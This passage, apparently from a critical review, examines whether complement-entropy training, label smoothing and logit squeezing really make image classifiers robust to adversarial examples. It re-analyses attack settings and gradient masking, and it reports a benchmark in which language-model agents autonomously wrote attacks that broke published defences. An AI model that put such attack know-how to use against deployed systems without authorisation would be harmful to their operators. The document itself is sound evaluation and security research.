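| Each other wrong class | +0.0001 | −0.0015 | −0.0014 |

The largest complement component is 12 times the largest cross-entropy component. The summed attack therefore mostly raises the strongest wrong class above the *other wrong classes* and does little to lower the correct class.

At the level of the logits, the two gradients can't oppose each other, for the same reason that COT's two training updates can't, so "push away" isn't quite the right description, at least at that level. In this example the gradients are almost perpendicular, so the larger one turns the attack sideways.

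The next table estimates how much that weakens the attack as the network's confidence varies and $q$ stays the same. The last column gives the ε that the summed attack needs, as a multiple of the ε that an attack on cross-entropy alone needs. It is calculated with the rough linear model from earlier, using thousands of inputs and independent Gaussian gradients for the ten logits.

| Correct-class probability | Largest cross-entropy component | Largest complement component | Angle between the sum and cross-entropy | ε needed |
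|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 7° | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 48° | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 80° | 1.11 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 84° | 1.19 |

At 99% confidence, adding the complement gradient makes the attack stronger than using cross-entropy alone. The cross-entropy gradient is spread over nine wrong classes, and the complement term concentrates the attack on the leading one while the push against the correct logit is still large enough to matter. At 99.9% confidence, that push is nearly lost, and the combined attack is weaker than cross-entropy alone.

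The benefit can be much larger when the class gradients cancel, as in the earlier classifier with three inputs and three wrong classes. With logit gaps of 7, 7.3 and 7.3, FGSM on cross-entropy alone raises all three inputs and needs ε = 7 to reach the decision boundary. The summed gradient has the right signs, so FGSM using it reaches the boundary at ε = 1.4.

The complement gradient can easily dominate the attack on images that the network classifies very confidently, but this doesn't mean the summed attack was always too weak. The sensible test is to run both versions of the attack and count an image as robust only if neither succeeds. Chen and colleagues report only the summed version, so their white-box errors are lower bounds on the error a one-step white-box attacker could cause.

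### Borrowed examples did more damage

The paper's transfer results show that these bounds were too low. On every architecture, images made for the baseline fooled the COT network more often than images made for the COT network itself. The difference ranged from 1.8 points for WideResNet to 6.4 for DenseNet. A white-box attacker could use the same images, so the transfer figures are better estimates of COT's error under attack. With these figures, the average gain over the baseline falls from 8.3 points to 4.7.

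A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is normally a strong sign of gradient masking, and Li and colleagues use the same test on their own defence. Here the result is harder to interpret. The COT network's cross-entropy gradient could point the wrong way, perhaps because flattening makes it average over too many classes, which would be gradient masking. But that gradient could also be useful, and the complement term the evaluators added to their attack could have misdirected the attack.

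Running FGSM on the COT networks with cross-entropy alone would separate these explanations. If the error rose above the transfer figure, the summed gradient would be the likely cause. If it stayed below, the networks themselves would probably be masking their gradients. The run would need no new training and only one backward pass per image.

### Is the transfer comparison fair?

Even the gain of 4.7 points probably overstates the benefit of COT. The COT network was tested on images made to attack a different network, whereas the baseline was tested on images made to attack it specifically. Almost any second network would do better than the baseline under those conditions, whatever its training method.

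This advantage can be large. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ordinary MNIST network with FGSM at ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, and its error was 89.4%. A network of the same kind had an error of 40.9% on examples made on an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. Their ordinary VGG-13 network had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.04, on the same scale, but 19.5% when the examples were made on a ResNet-56. The VGG-13 had no defense, so the 19.5-point gain came entirely from making the examples on a different network.

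In both cases the two networks differed more than a COT network and a baseline of the same architecture would, so the advantage in COT's test was presumably smaller. It could still account for much of a gain of 2 to 7 points. The test lacked a control, a second cross-entropy network trained from a different random starting point and attacked with the same borrowed images. Only the difference in accuracy between that network and the COT network would measure COT's effect.

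Chen and colleagues also suggest that the transfer gain occurs because the attack leaves out the complement gradients. This doesn't explain much, because the attack on the baseline left them out too. It is also hard to reconcile with their explanation of the white-box gain, which is that the attack includes the complement gradient. A network that resists attacks both with and without this gradient might really be more robust, but then neither explanation is needed.

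### Ten steps instead of one

An appendix to the COT paper repeats the transfer test with ten steps of BIM. The last column below shows COT's accuracy, calculated as 100% minus its error.

| Model | Baseline error | COT error, transfer | Gain | COT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 88.00% | 84.36% | 3.64 | 15.64% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 84.56% | 83.77% | 0.79 | 16.23% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 87.79% | 86.43% | 1.36 | 13.57% |
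| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.97% | 80.85% | 1.12 | 19.15% |
| DenseNet-BC-121 | 86.95% | 83.66% | 3.29 | 16.34% |

COT still has the lower error in every row, but its average gain is only 2.0 points. The smallest gain, 0.79 points, is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. All five gains also include whatever advantage COT got from being tested on borrowed images.

The last column matters more than the gains because it puts an upper bound on the COT networks' robust accuracy. Every borrowed image that fools a COT network is an adversarial example for that network, however the attacker found it. If the iterative attack kept the same limit of 0.1, the true robust accuracy of the COT ResNet-110 is at most 15.64%. Its accuracy under white-box FGSM was 47.28%, which is too high by at least 31 points. For the other four networks, the FGSM figure is too high by at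 least 24 to 27 points, depending on the network.

These numbers come from an attack that never used the COT networks' gradients, so a properly set up white-box version should be at least as effective. Chen and colleagues didn't report one in this paper, but they wrote that COT's behaviour under more advanced attacks needed further investigation. They later ran some white-box attacks for the GCE paper. The abstract on the ICLR conference site claims robustness only to "single-step" attacks. The version on Google's research site claims robustness to adversarial attacks in general, which the experiments don't support.

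### How large was the perturbation?

It is still unclear which pixel scale the limit of 0.1 refers to in these experiments. The limit would be 25.5/255 if pixels ran from 0 to 1, and half that on the −1-to-1 scale the paper used for its house-number experiments. The instructions in the released COT code cover only training and one result on unattacked images, so they give no ε. The GCE repository does include a script for PGD.

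The perturbation would be only about 5/255 if the experiments normalised each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The released code derives from pytorch-cifar, a popular training script that does this, but the repository's CIFAR-10 code is labelled a reimplementation, so the original experiments may have differed.

The paper cites Goodfellow and colleagues for the value 0.1, but that doesn't settle the matter either. They used 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, and their network had an error rate of 87.15% under FGSM.

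The baseline errors suggest that the COT paper used one of the smaller budgets. With pixels from 0 to 1, FGSM at ε = 0.04 gave an ordinary ResNet-56 an error of about 85% in the GCE paper and 87% in Li and colleagues' experiments. The COT paper's baselines had errors of only 59% to 70% at ε = 0.1. If that value were on the same scale, the step would be two and a half times as large, and such low errors would be surprising. This is a guess about the scale, because the architectures and training runs differ.

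The scale Chen and colleagues used affects comparisons with other papers but not those within each row of the tables, provided they used one scale throughout. An error of 52.72% at 5/255 would be a weaker result than the same error at 25.5/255, and neither budget matches the 8/255 that most later work on CIFAR-10 uses.

### Independent tests

No group independent of COT's inventors appears to have published a replication of its FGSM results. Li and colleagues cite COT but compare their own method only with GCE, and they copied GCE's CIFAR-10 figures from the original paper instead of retraining the networks. A replication would be fairly easy, since the released code can train a PreAct ResNet-18 with or without COT. Researchers would need to state the pixel scale, attack the COT network through cross-entropy as well as the summed gradient, and include a second baseline for the transfer test.

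## Do complement-trained models withstand iterative attacks?

Complement-trained models mostly do not withstand iterative attacks. In the GCE paper, Chen and colleagues attacked a COT network on CIFAR-10 with 40 steps of MIM at ε = 0.04, and its accuracy fell to zero. A GCE network did somewhat better, keeping 5.91% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at the same ε.

None of these networks was trained on adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for MNIST, a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet. They set GCE's α to 1/3. They scaled MNIST and CIFAR-10 pixels to between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.04 is 10.2/255, slightly more than the usual 8/255. BIM took 10 steps, and MIM and PGD took 40.

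They also ran two attacks that have no ε limit. JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, is the attack Papernot used to test defensive distillation. The C&W attack, from Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes the model predict a chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy under each attack. Chen and colleagues report no PGD result for COT.

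| Attack | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | COT | GCE | MNIST: cross-entropy | COT | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.76% | 33.62% | 41.22% | 38.88% | 51.8% | 62.74% |
| BIM | 0.25% | 7.49% | 19.59% | 2.15% | 4.35% | 34.49% |
| MIM | 0% | 0% | 15.44% | 2.29% | 4.26% | 39.81% |
| PGD | 0% | – | 5.91% | 1.58% | – | 9.55% |
| JSMA | 1.09% | 8.25% | 18.72% | 1.53% | 11.13% | 26.24% |
| C&W | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 11.9% | 25.6% |

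The first four rows use ε = 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.2 for MNIST. JSMA could change 7% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and 25% in an MNIST image.

The COT network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is zero under MIM, so its true robust accuracy at this budget is zero, and the 33.62% it kept under FGSM was entirely false robustness. The MIM result also rules out rounding the gradient to exactly zero on some images as an explanation for the FGSM figure, because MIM would never have moved those images and the network would have kept classifying them correctly. A badly aimed first step is still a possible cause.

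COT could still have moved the decision boundaries slightly. A budget of 10/255 is too large to reveal that, because the ordinary network's accuracy is already zero. A test at 1/255 or 2/255 would have been more likely to detect a small real gain.

### Attacks without a limit

The C&W row should be read differently from the rows above it because the attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, so a working attack should always succeed. The useful measurement is how large a change it needed, which Chen and colleagues don't report. GCE's 25.6% on MNIST therefore means that the search failed on about a quarter of the images. COT's 0% on CIFAR-10 shows that the search worked, but not how large the changes were.

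The attack may have run for too few iterations. When Li and colleagues ran C&W on an ordinary LeNet-5, its accuracy on MNIST was 42.2% with 100 iterations and 0% with 1,000. Chen and colleagues also used 1,000 iterations, but fooling a GCE network could take more than fooling an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues consider 1,000 on the low side for C&W, because the attack also has to find the right balance between fooling the network and keeping the change to the image small.

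Softmax saturation probably doesn't explain the C&W result, because that attack works on the logits. It could have contributed to the JSMA result if that attack used probabilities rather than logits. Either way, resistance to JSMA is poor evidence of robustness, since defensive distillation also blocked that attack without moving the decision boundaries.

### Where the iterative attacks disagree

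At ε = 0.2, the ordinary MNIST network's accuracies under BIM, MIM and PGD are within a point of one another, while the GCE network's differ by up to 30 points. The next table shows how the GCE network's accuracy changes with the budget.

| Attack on GCE | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.66% | 62.74% | 47.21% | 41.22% | 14.82% | 11.81% |
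| BIM | 61.92% | 34.49% | 33.45% | 19.59% | 3.03% | 1.97% |
| MIM | 61.18% | 39.81% | 38.78% | 15.44% | 13.10% | 12.69% |
| PGD | 51.85% | 9.55% | 2.22% | 5.91% | 1.89% | 1.66% |

On MNIST, accuracy under MIM barely changes between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, while accuracy under PGD falls to 2.22%, so the MIM figure at 0.3 overstates robustness by at least 36 points. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2, a single FGSM step does more damage than 40 steps of MIM, which is one of the standard warning signs of an unreliable robustness evaluation. The gap between MIM and PGD makes GCE's improvement over the baseline under MIM the least believable in the table, though Chen and colleagues single it out as the largest.

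One possible cause is that only PGD starts from a random point. If rounding had set the gradient to exactly zero on about a third of the MNIST images, FGSM, BIM and MIM would leave those images unchanged at every ε, while PGD's random noise could move them to a point with a usable gradient. That would explain most of the MNIST plateau. It can't explain the CIFAR-10 plateau, because BIM left only 1.97% of those images correctly classified, so at most 1.97% could have had a zero gradient.

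Step size is the other possible cause. BIM and MIM took $r$ steps of size $\varepsilon/r$, which add up to exactly ε, so a pixel value can reach the edge of the box only if all its steps go the same way. If three of BIM's ten steps go the wrong way, the value finishes only 0.4ε from where it started. Running more steps doesn't help, because each step shrinks to keep the total at ε.

Chen and colleagues don't state a separate step size for PGD. Li and colleagues, who say they followed the GCE paper's attack settings, give 0.01 for every iterative attack. With 40 steps of that size, PGD could travel 0.4 in total, ten times the smallest CIFAR-10 budget, which left plenty of room to change direction. PGD's advantage may therefore come from longer steps as much as from the random start. Either way, small steps from the original image worked against the ordinary network but not against the GCE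 network, so GCE seems to have made the gradients near the original images less useful for attacks.

### Which loss did the attacks maximise?

The paper defines FGSM, BIM and MIM with "the training loss function". Read literally, this means that the attacks maximised cross-entropy on the ordinary network and GCE on the GCE network. Chen and colleagues name cross-entropy as the attack loss only in their separate tests of adversarially trained networks.

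The released code doesn't settle the question. Chen and colleagues instruct users to run the PGD script with a `--GCE` option, which could select the attack's loss or merely identify the kind of network.

The choice makes no difference to FGSM when the wrong classes are exactly equal. In that case the complement part of GCE's gradient vanishes, and the rest is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $\alpha p_g^\alpha$, which has the same signs. But suppose the wrong classes are slightly uneven, as in the earlier ten-class calculation for COT, where one wrong class has $q = 0.2$, the other eight have $q = 0.1$, and the correct class has a probability of 0.999. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the logits are then

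| Logit | Cross-entropy | GCE, α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | −0.0010 | −0.0003 |
| Strongest wrong class | +0.0002 | +0.0505 |
| Each other wrong class | +0.0001 | −0.0063 |

Under GCE, the push on the strongest wrong class is about 150 times the push on the correct class, compared with about 12 times in COT's summed attack. The complement part starts to outweigh the push on the correct logit at about 85% confidence, compared with 99% for COT's attack. In the rough linear model used earlier, an attack that follows the GCE gradient at 99.9% confidence needs an ε about 1.2 times as large as one that follows the cross-entropy gradient.

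That is a modest handicap for a single-step attack. Iterative attacks face a more basic problem, because a higher GCE loss doesn't always mean a better attack. The loss can't exceed 0, and it approaches 0 whenever one wrong class holds nearly all the leftover probability, even if the network is still confident in the correct answer. If a network gives the horse 0.90 and the dog almost all of the other 0.10, the prediction is correct and the loss is close to 0. If it gives the horse 0.02 and splits the rest equally among nine wrong classes, the prediction is wrong and the loss is −0.27. Judged by GCE loss, the correct prediction would count as the more successful attack.

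GCE divides by $1-p_g$, which float32 rounds to zero once the correct class is far enough ahead. Any implementation therefore needs a workaround, but the paper doesn't describe one.

None of this shows that the attacks maximised GCE. If they did, the comparison with the ordinary network was unfair, because the attacks used a sound loss on one network and an unsound loss on the other. If they maximised cross-entropy, the comparison was fair in that respect, and the disagreement between MIM and PGD must come from the network's gradients and the step sizes. Someone with the released code could answer this in an afternoon by attacking a GCE network with each loss, and then with plain logit differences aimed at every wrong class.

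Publishing the attack's loss curves would help show whether it had converged, but such curves are a poor substitute for accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks at ε = 0.1 on two adversarially trained networks. The areas under the two networks' loss curves differed by about 14%, but their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by nearly 60 points. Part of that mismatch comes from measuring the curves and accuracies at different values of ε.

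### An attack by a language-model agent

Language-model agents later attacked GCE in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether agents that can write and run code can break published defences without human help. It contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce altered images within a fixed budget. It works in four stages: run the model, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend that to a multi-step attack.

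An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the GCE model's accuracy from 99.6% to 0.6%. The results table has only dashes for the other five agents on this defence. Those dashes are weak evidence that GCE is hard to attack, because the agents often failed before the attack began. Even the most successful one got 31 of the 51 real implementations to run in the required form.

The results table has no dataset label, but the dataset is almost certainly MNIST. Chen and colleagues' GCE networks had 99.33% accuracy on unattacked MNIST images and 92.82% on CIFAR-10, so 99.6% fits only MNIST. The benchmark's budget for MNIST, ε = 0.3, is large, but the certified network that Croce and Hein tested still keeps at least 93.32% accuracy at that budget.

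The agent's 0.6% is unsurprising, since Chen and colleagues' own PGD result at that budget was 2.22%. It mainly confirms that PGD was close to the truth and that MIM, at 38.78%, was far from it. The benchmark comes with the caveat that a successful attack doesn't definitively break a defence, because the tested implementation may be simplified or use poor settings. This caveat matters less here than for most of the other defences, because the original paper had already reported nearly the same outcome.

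The conference version of the benchmark (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and an ensemble of agents broke 37%, but the abstract gives no separate figure for GCE. Nobody appears to have published results with 2026 models.

### Are the small gains under PGD real?

The best case for GCE is that it preserves some accuracy under PGD. Chen and colleagues tested four datasets with three perturbation budgets each, and the GCE network was more accurate than the ordinary one in all twelve comparisons. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.04, its accuracy was 2.94%, against 0.04% for the ordinary network, and on Tiny ImageNet it was 9.52% against zero. Training needed no attacked images or second network, and accuracy on unattacked images rose slightly. They call this "adversarial defense for free".

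The gains are too consistent to be due to chance in the choice of test images, but each is a difference between two upper bounds on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.04, the ordinary network's true robust accuracy is 0%, and GCE's is somewhere between 0% and 5.91%. Chen and colleagues don't describe repeating PGD from different starting points, targeting each wrong class in turn within the budget, or using transfer attacks, any of which could lower the 5.91%. Even if 5.91% is the true figure, it is far below the 41.50% that ordinary adversarial training achieved in the same paper at the same budget.

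Differences between training runs could also account for some of the gains on MNIST. Li and colleagues trained their own LeNet-5 with cross-entropy and kept the GCE paper's attack settings. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, their network had an accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 46.85% for Chen and colleagues' cross-entropy network and 51.85% for the GCE network. GCE's gain is therefore 5 points over Chen and colleagues' baseline but only 2.85 over Li and colleagues'. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3, the two baselines differed by 17 points (31.8% and 14.99%). But under PGD at ε = 0.2, GCE's 9.55% is still well above both baselines, which had 3.3% and 1.58%.

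Li and colleagues also trained their own GCE networks on the two larger datasets, using VGG-13, a plainer convolutional network. They used smaller perturbation budgets and ten attack steps, and included SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from how the model's outputs change under small random perturbations. These are the accuracies at ε = 0.015 (3.8/255), with their own method listed as "PC loss".

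| Attack | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | GCE | PC loss | Tiny ImageNet: cross-entropy | GCE | PC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 64.5% | 67.7% | 38.2% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| PGD | 0.4% | 9.1% | 52.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 15.8% |
| MIM | 0.3% | 7.4% | 48.9% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 14.6% |
| SPSA | 3.9% | 11.5% | 22.1% | 6.3% | 7.3% | 16.2% |

On Tiny ImageNet, GCE's advantage under PGD is 0.2 points, and at ε = 0.005 GCE did worse than cross-entropy, with 8.9% against 11.3%. This result is hard to reconcile with the 9.52% that Chen and colleagues report at a budget more than twice as large. The networks differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a robustness gain that disappears when the architecture changes is of little use. Li and colleagues suggest that with many classes the correct class gets a lower probability, which leaves a smaller gap for flattening to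 widen.

The CIFAR-100 results are the best independent evidence in GCE's favour. The GCE network kept 9.1% accuracy under PGD, and SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients, was no more effective than PGD. The cross-entropy baseline was weak, though. It classified only 40.2% of unattacked images correctly, whereas Chen and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-56 reached 68.1%. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the GCE network still got about 14% right and the cross-entropy network 1%. Some of that difference may be real, but a properly trained baseline could shrink it.

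A convincing test would need several training runs per method, budgets small enough for ordinary networks to keep some accuracy, and a more varied set of attacks than BIM, MIM and PGD. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. They advise testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

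### What happened to similar defences

Li and colleagues designed the PC loss, short for "probabilistically compact", to improve on GCE. Instead of flattening the wrong classes, it penalises each one that comes within a set margin of the correct class:

$$L_{\mathrm{PC}} = \sum_{j\neq g}\max(0,\; p_j + \xi - p_g)$$

With ξ = 0.995, the penalty reaches zero only when the correct class has nearly all the probability. A second term discourages large gaps between the top logit and the others, so that the network can't eliminate the first penalty just by scaling up its logits.

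The table above shows a strong sign of gradient masking for this method. On CIFAR-100 it kept 52.6% under PGD but only 22.1% under SPSA, so the PGD figure is at least 30 points too high. Li and colleagues argue that their method doesn't mask gradients, partly because white-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, but their evidence comes from MNIST-like datasets, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, not CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the PC loss also shows GCE's odd pattern. As ε rose from 0.04 to 0.2, accuracy fell only from 34.3% to 32.4% under MIM, but from 27.6% to 7.5% under PGD.

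Other defences built on related ideas have done worse under careful attack. Pang and colleagues' replacement for cross-entropy trains the network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class, and AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues found that its largest logit was typically near 0 and all the others near −200, so the top class had a very large lead and the wrong classes were roughly level. Dividing the logits by a constant, which makes attacks work against defensive distillation, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Aiming directly at each wrong class's target point lowered it to under 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

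In an earlier defence, Pang and colleagues trained several networks together and averaged their predictions. The loss rewarded entropy in the averaged prediction and differences in how the networks spread their wrong-class probabilities. They hoped that an image that fooled one network would then be less likely to fool the others.

The original tests used ten steps of size ε/10, exactly the setting that Chen and colleagues used for BIM. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the ensemble seemed more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, and suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. They strengthened the attack in stages on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01:

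| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Changing the step size alone removed nearly half of the apparent robustness. The GCE network's 19.59% under BIM came from steps chosen by the same rule, and PGD reduced that figure to 5.91% without any of the later refinements.

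## Do label smoothing and logit squeezing give lasting protection?

Label smoothing and logit squeezing don't give lasting protection on their own. Networks trained with them have been more accurate than adversarially trained networks under FGSM and ordinary PGD, but better attacks with the same budget reduced their accuracy to near zero. Like COT and GCE, both methods push the wrong classes towards equal probability, but researchers have attacked COT and GCE much less thoroughly.

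### What the two methods reward

Label smoothing with factor α takes a share α of the target away from the correct class $y$ and divides it equally among all $K$ classes:

$$t_j = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[j=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and α = 0.9, the target is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each wrong one. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs these probabilities, which requires the correct logit to exceed each wrong one by $\ln(0.19/0.09) \approx 0.75$.

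Fu and colleagues rewrite the loss in terms of the leads $M_j = z_y - z_j$:

$$L = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-M_j}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j\neq y} M_j$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the leads grow. The second adds a penalty of $\alpha/K$ for each unit of lead. The derivative with respect to $M_j$ is $\alpha/K - p_j$, so the two terms balance only when every wrong class has a probability of $\alpha/K$. The logits that Fu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 networks came close to meeting this condition.

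| α | Correct target | Each wrong target | Ideal lead | Measured logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no limit | −5 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

The cross-entropy term flattens the wrong classes, because for any given average lead it is lowest when all the leads are equal. The smoothing penalty depends only on the average lead, so it doesn't flatten them by itself. An ordinary network can also lower the cross-entropy term by increasing every lead, but smoothing penalizes this.

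Label smoothing can have almost the same effect as complement entropy. Take the earlier network that gave 0.70 to horse, 0.20 to dog and 0.05 each to cat and ship. With α = 0.4 and four classes, the smoothed targets are 0.70 for horse and 0.10 for each of the others. A unit step on the smoothed loss doesn't change the horse logit, lowers the dog logit by 0.10 and raises the cat and ship logits by 0.05 each. COT's complement update also leaves the horse logit unchanged, lowers the dog logit by 0.103 and raises the other two by 0.051 each. The methods differ once the horse's probability passes 0.70, because label smoothing then pushes it back down while COT keeps raising it.

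Logit squeezing adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the loss for each batch of images:

$$\sum_k L(x_k, y_k) + \beta\,\lVert Z\rVert_F$$

Here $\lVert Z\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits in the batch, and β sets the penalty's strength. This penalty also favours equal logits for the wrong classes. For a single image with logits of 3, 2, 0 and 0, replacing the three wrong logits with their average, 0.67, lowers the penalty from 3.6 to 3.2 and cross-entropy from 0.38 to 0.26. Unlike label smoothing, squeezing also limits the logits' absolute size. Adding 100 to every logit greatly increases the squeezing penalty without changing the label-smoothing loss.

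Smaller logits can help only if training shrinks the gradient gap more than the logit gap.

### The early evidence

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow tried label smoothing in a 2016 book chapter as a lower-compute replacement for defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke that year. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* describes the chapter's result as "a small amount of robustness".

Kannan and colleagues arrived at logit squeezing by accident. They were testing logit pairing, which penalises the squared difference between the logits of two images. As a control, they paired unrelated training images, and this made the network much more robust to PGD. Averaged over random pairs, the penalty is twice the variance of the logits across images, so it discourages large logits much as squeezing does. They then penalised the size of the logits directly, and on MNIST this worked slightly better.

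Under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing had an accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Its training images also had random Gaussian noise added, and noise alone accounted for about 25%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 trained with label smoothing had only 1.6% accuracy under PGD.

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) makes a stronger case for smoothing. It compares the standard method, which spreads the probability taken from the correct class equally over the wrong classes, with three variants. One gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit, another gives all of it to the strongest wrong class, and the third spreads it over the wrong classes but gives more to those with lower logits. They report that all four methods made networks more robust than ordinary training did,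 with no extra computation and little difference between them.

Their theoretical example shows a gain that can't come from gradient masking, because it uses a two-class linear classifier, for which FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Each feature $j$ has a mean of $+\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other, and a variance of $\mu_j$. The most accurate classifier on unattacked data weights all features equally. The most robust one weights each feature in proportion to $(\mu_j - \varepsilon)/\mu_j$ and ignores features with $\mu_j < \varepsilon$, because the attacker can reverse them. At ε = 0.1, features with means of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 get weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Training with a variant of label smoothing moved the weights toward the robust ones and improved accuracy under attack. But the example has only one wrong class, so there are no differences among wrong classes to flatten,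 and the result is a poor guide to a ten-class network.

In their explanation for deep networks, they adapt the linear estimate of Shafahi and colleagues but mistakenly put 1 in the numerator instead of the logit gap. They then argue that smoothing helps because it shrinks the gradient gap. By that formula, halving every logit would double a network's robustness, even though it would not move any decision boundary.

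The MNIST results also look suspicious. The table shows accuracy under BIM for LeNet networks trained using standard label smoothing, with ε on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 11.4% | 0% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.005 | 94.6% | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.4 | 94.2% | 39.8% | 16.5% |
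| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |

Doubling the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the lightly smoothed network's accuracy by 0.2 points and the adversarially trained network's by 44. At ε = 0.5 an attacker could turn every image the same grey, so a network whose accuracy barely changes at 0.4 has probably stopped the attack's search rather than moved its decision boundaries. The lightly smoothed network also did far better than the heavily smoothed one, although it should still be quite confident, since the ideal logit lead for the correct class is about 7.5 at α = 0.005. Lower confidence therefore can't be the whole explanation.

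Goibert and Dohmatob also ran the C&W attack, which reduced the lightly smoothed network's accuracy to 2.2%, about the same as the ordinary network's 2.6%. That attack has no limit on ε, so it doesn't give the true accuracy at ε = 0.4. They acknowledge in a footnote that they ran C&W for too few iterations on two other networks, and that more iterations would have broken those networks.

### What did Gaussian noise add?

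Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing alone makes a network slightly less robust. On MNIST it shrank the gradient gap, but it also shrank the logit gap enough to cancel the benefit. When they also added Gaussian noise to the training images, the gradient gap fell much further and accuracy under PGD rose sharply.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest that smoothing and squeezing control the gradients only at the training images, while an attacked image lies slightly away from them. Adding noise during training extends this control to a region around each image. The next table gives their MNIST results at ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, with α = 0.2 for smoothing, β = 2 for squeezing and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They made the transferred images on an ordinary network.

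| Training | No attack | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 99.23% | 11.75% | 89.71% |
| Smoothing alone | 99.36% | 0.00% | 29.33% |
| Smoothing and noise | 99.20% | 76.81% | 89.50% |
| Squeezing alone | 64.14% | 0.00% | 24.52% |
| Squeezing and noise | 99.21% | 79.13% | 89.47% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% | 96.81% |

Adding label smoothing to noise raised white-box accuracy by 65 points but did not improve accuracy on transferred images, and logit squeezing shows the same pattern. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, since a transfer attack doesn't use the target model's gradients. The pattern doesn't prove masking, though, because the transferred images may have been too weak to reveal a real improvement over noise alone.

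Noise also affects robustness to one-step and iterative attacks differently. For a CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.95, raising the noise from 20 to 30 on a 0-to-255 scale lowered FGSM accuracy from 75.25% to 64.77% but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.00% to 53.93%. Shafahi and colleagues explain that more noise extends the flattened region further from the image, where iterative attacks search. But the 11-point gain disappeared when PGD used the margin loss instead of cross-entropy, with accuracy going from 41.29% to 40.68%.

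Their best CIFAR-10 result came from logit squeezing with β = 10. At ε = 8/255 and noise of 20, the network had 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. It was also more accurate on unattacked images.

Shafahi and colleagues then attacked a similar squeezed network much harder. Nine random restarts made little difference, but increasing the attack on the margin loss from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy from 49.73% to 40.94%. They call this a slight decrease, but it puts the network below the adversarially trained one, which had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also checked that accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change pixels without limit. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, by contrast, one ballot-reading network still had 16% accuracy under MIM at ε = 255/255. Although the squeezed network passed this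 check, its 20-step accuracy was at least 8.8 points too high.

### A smoothed network under ten attacks

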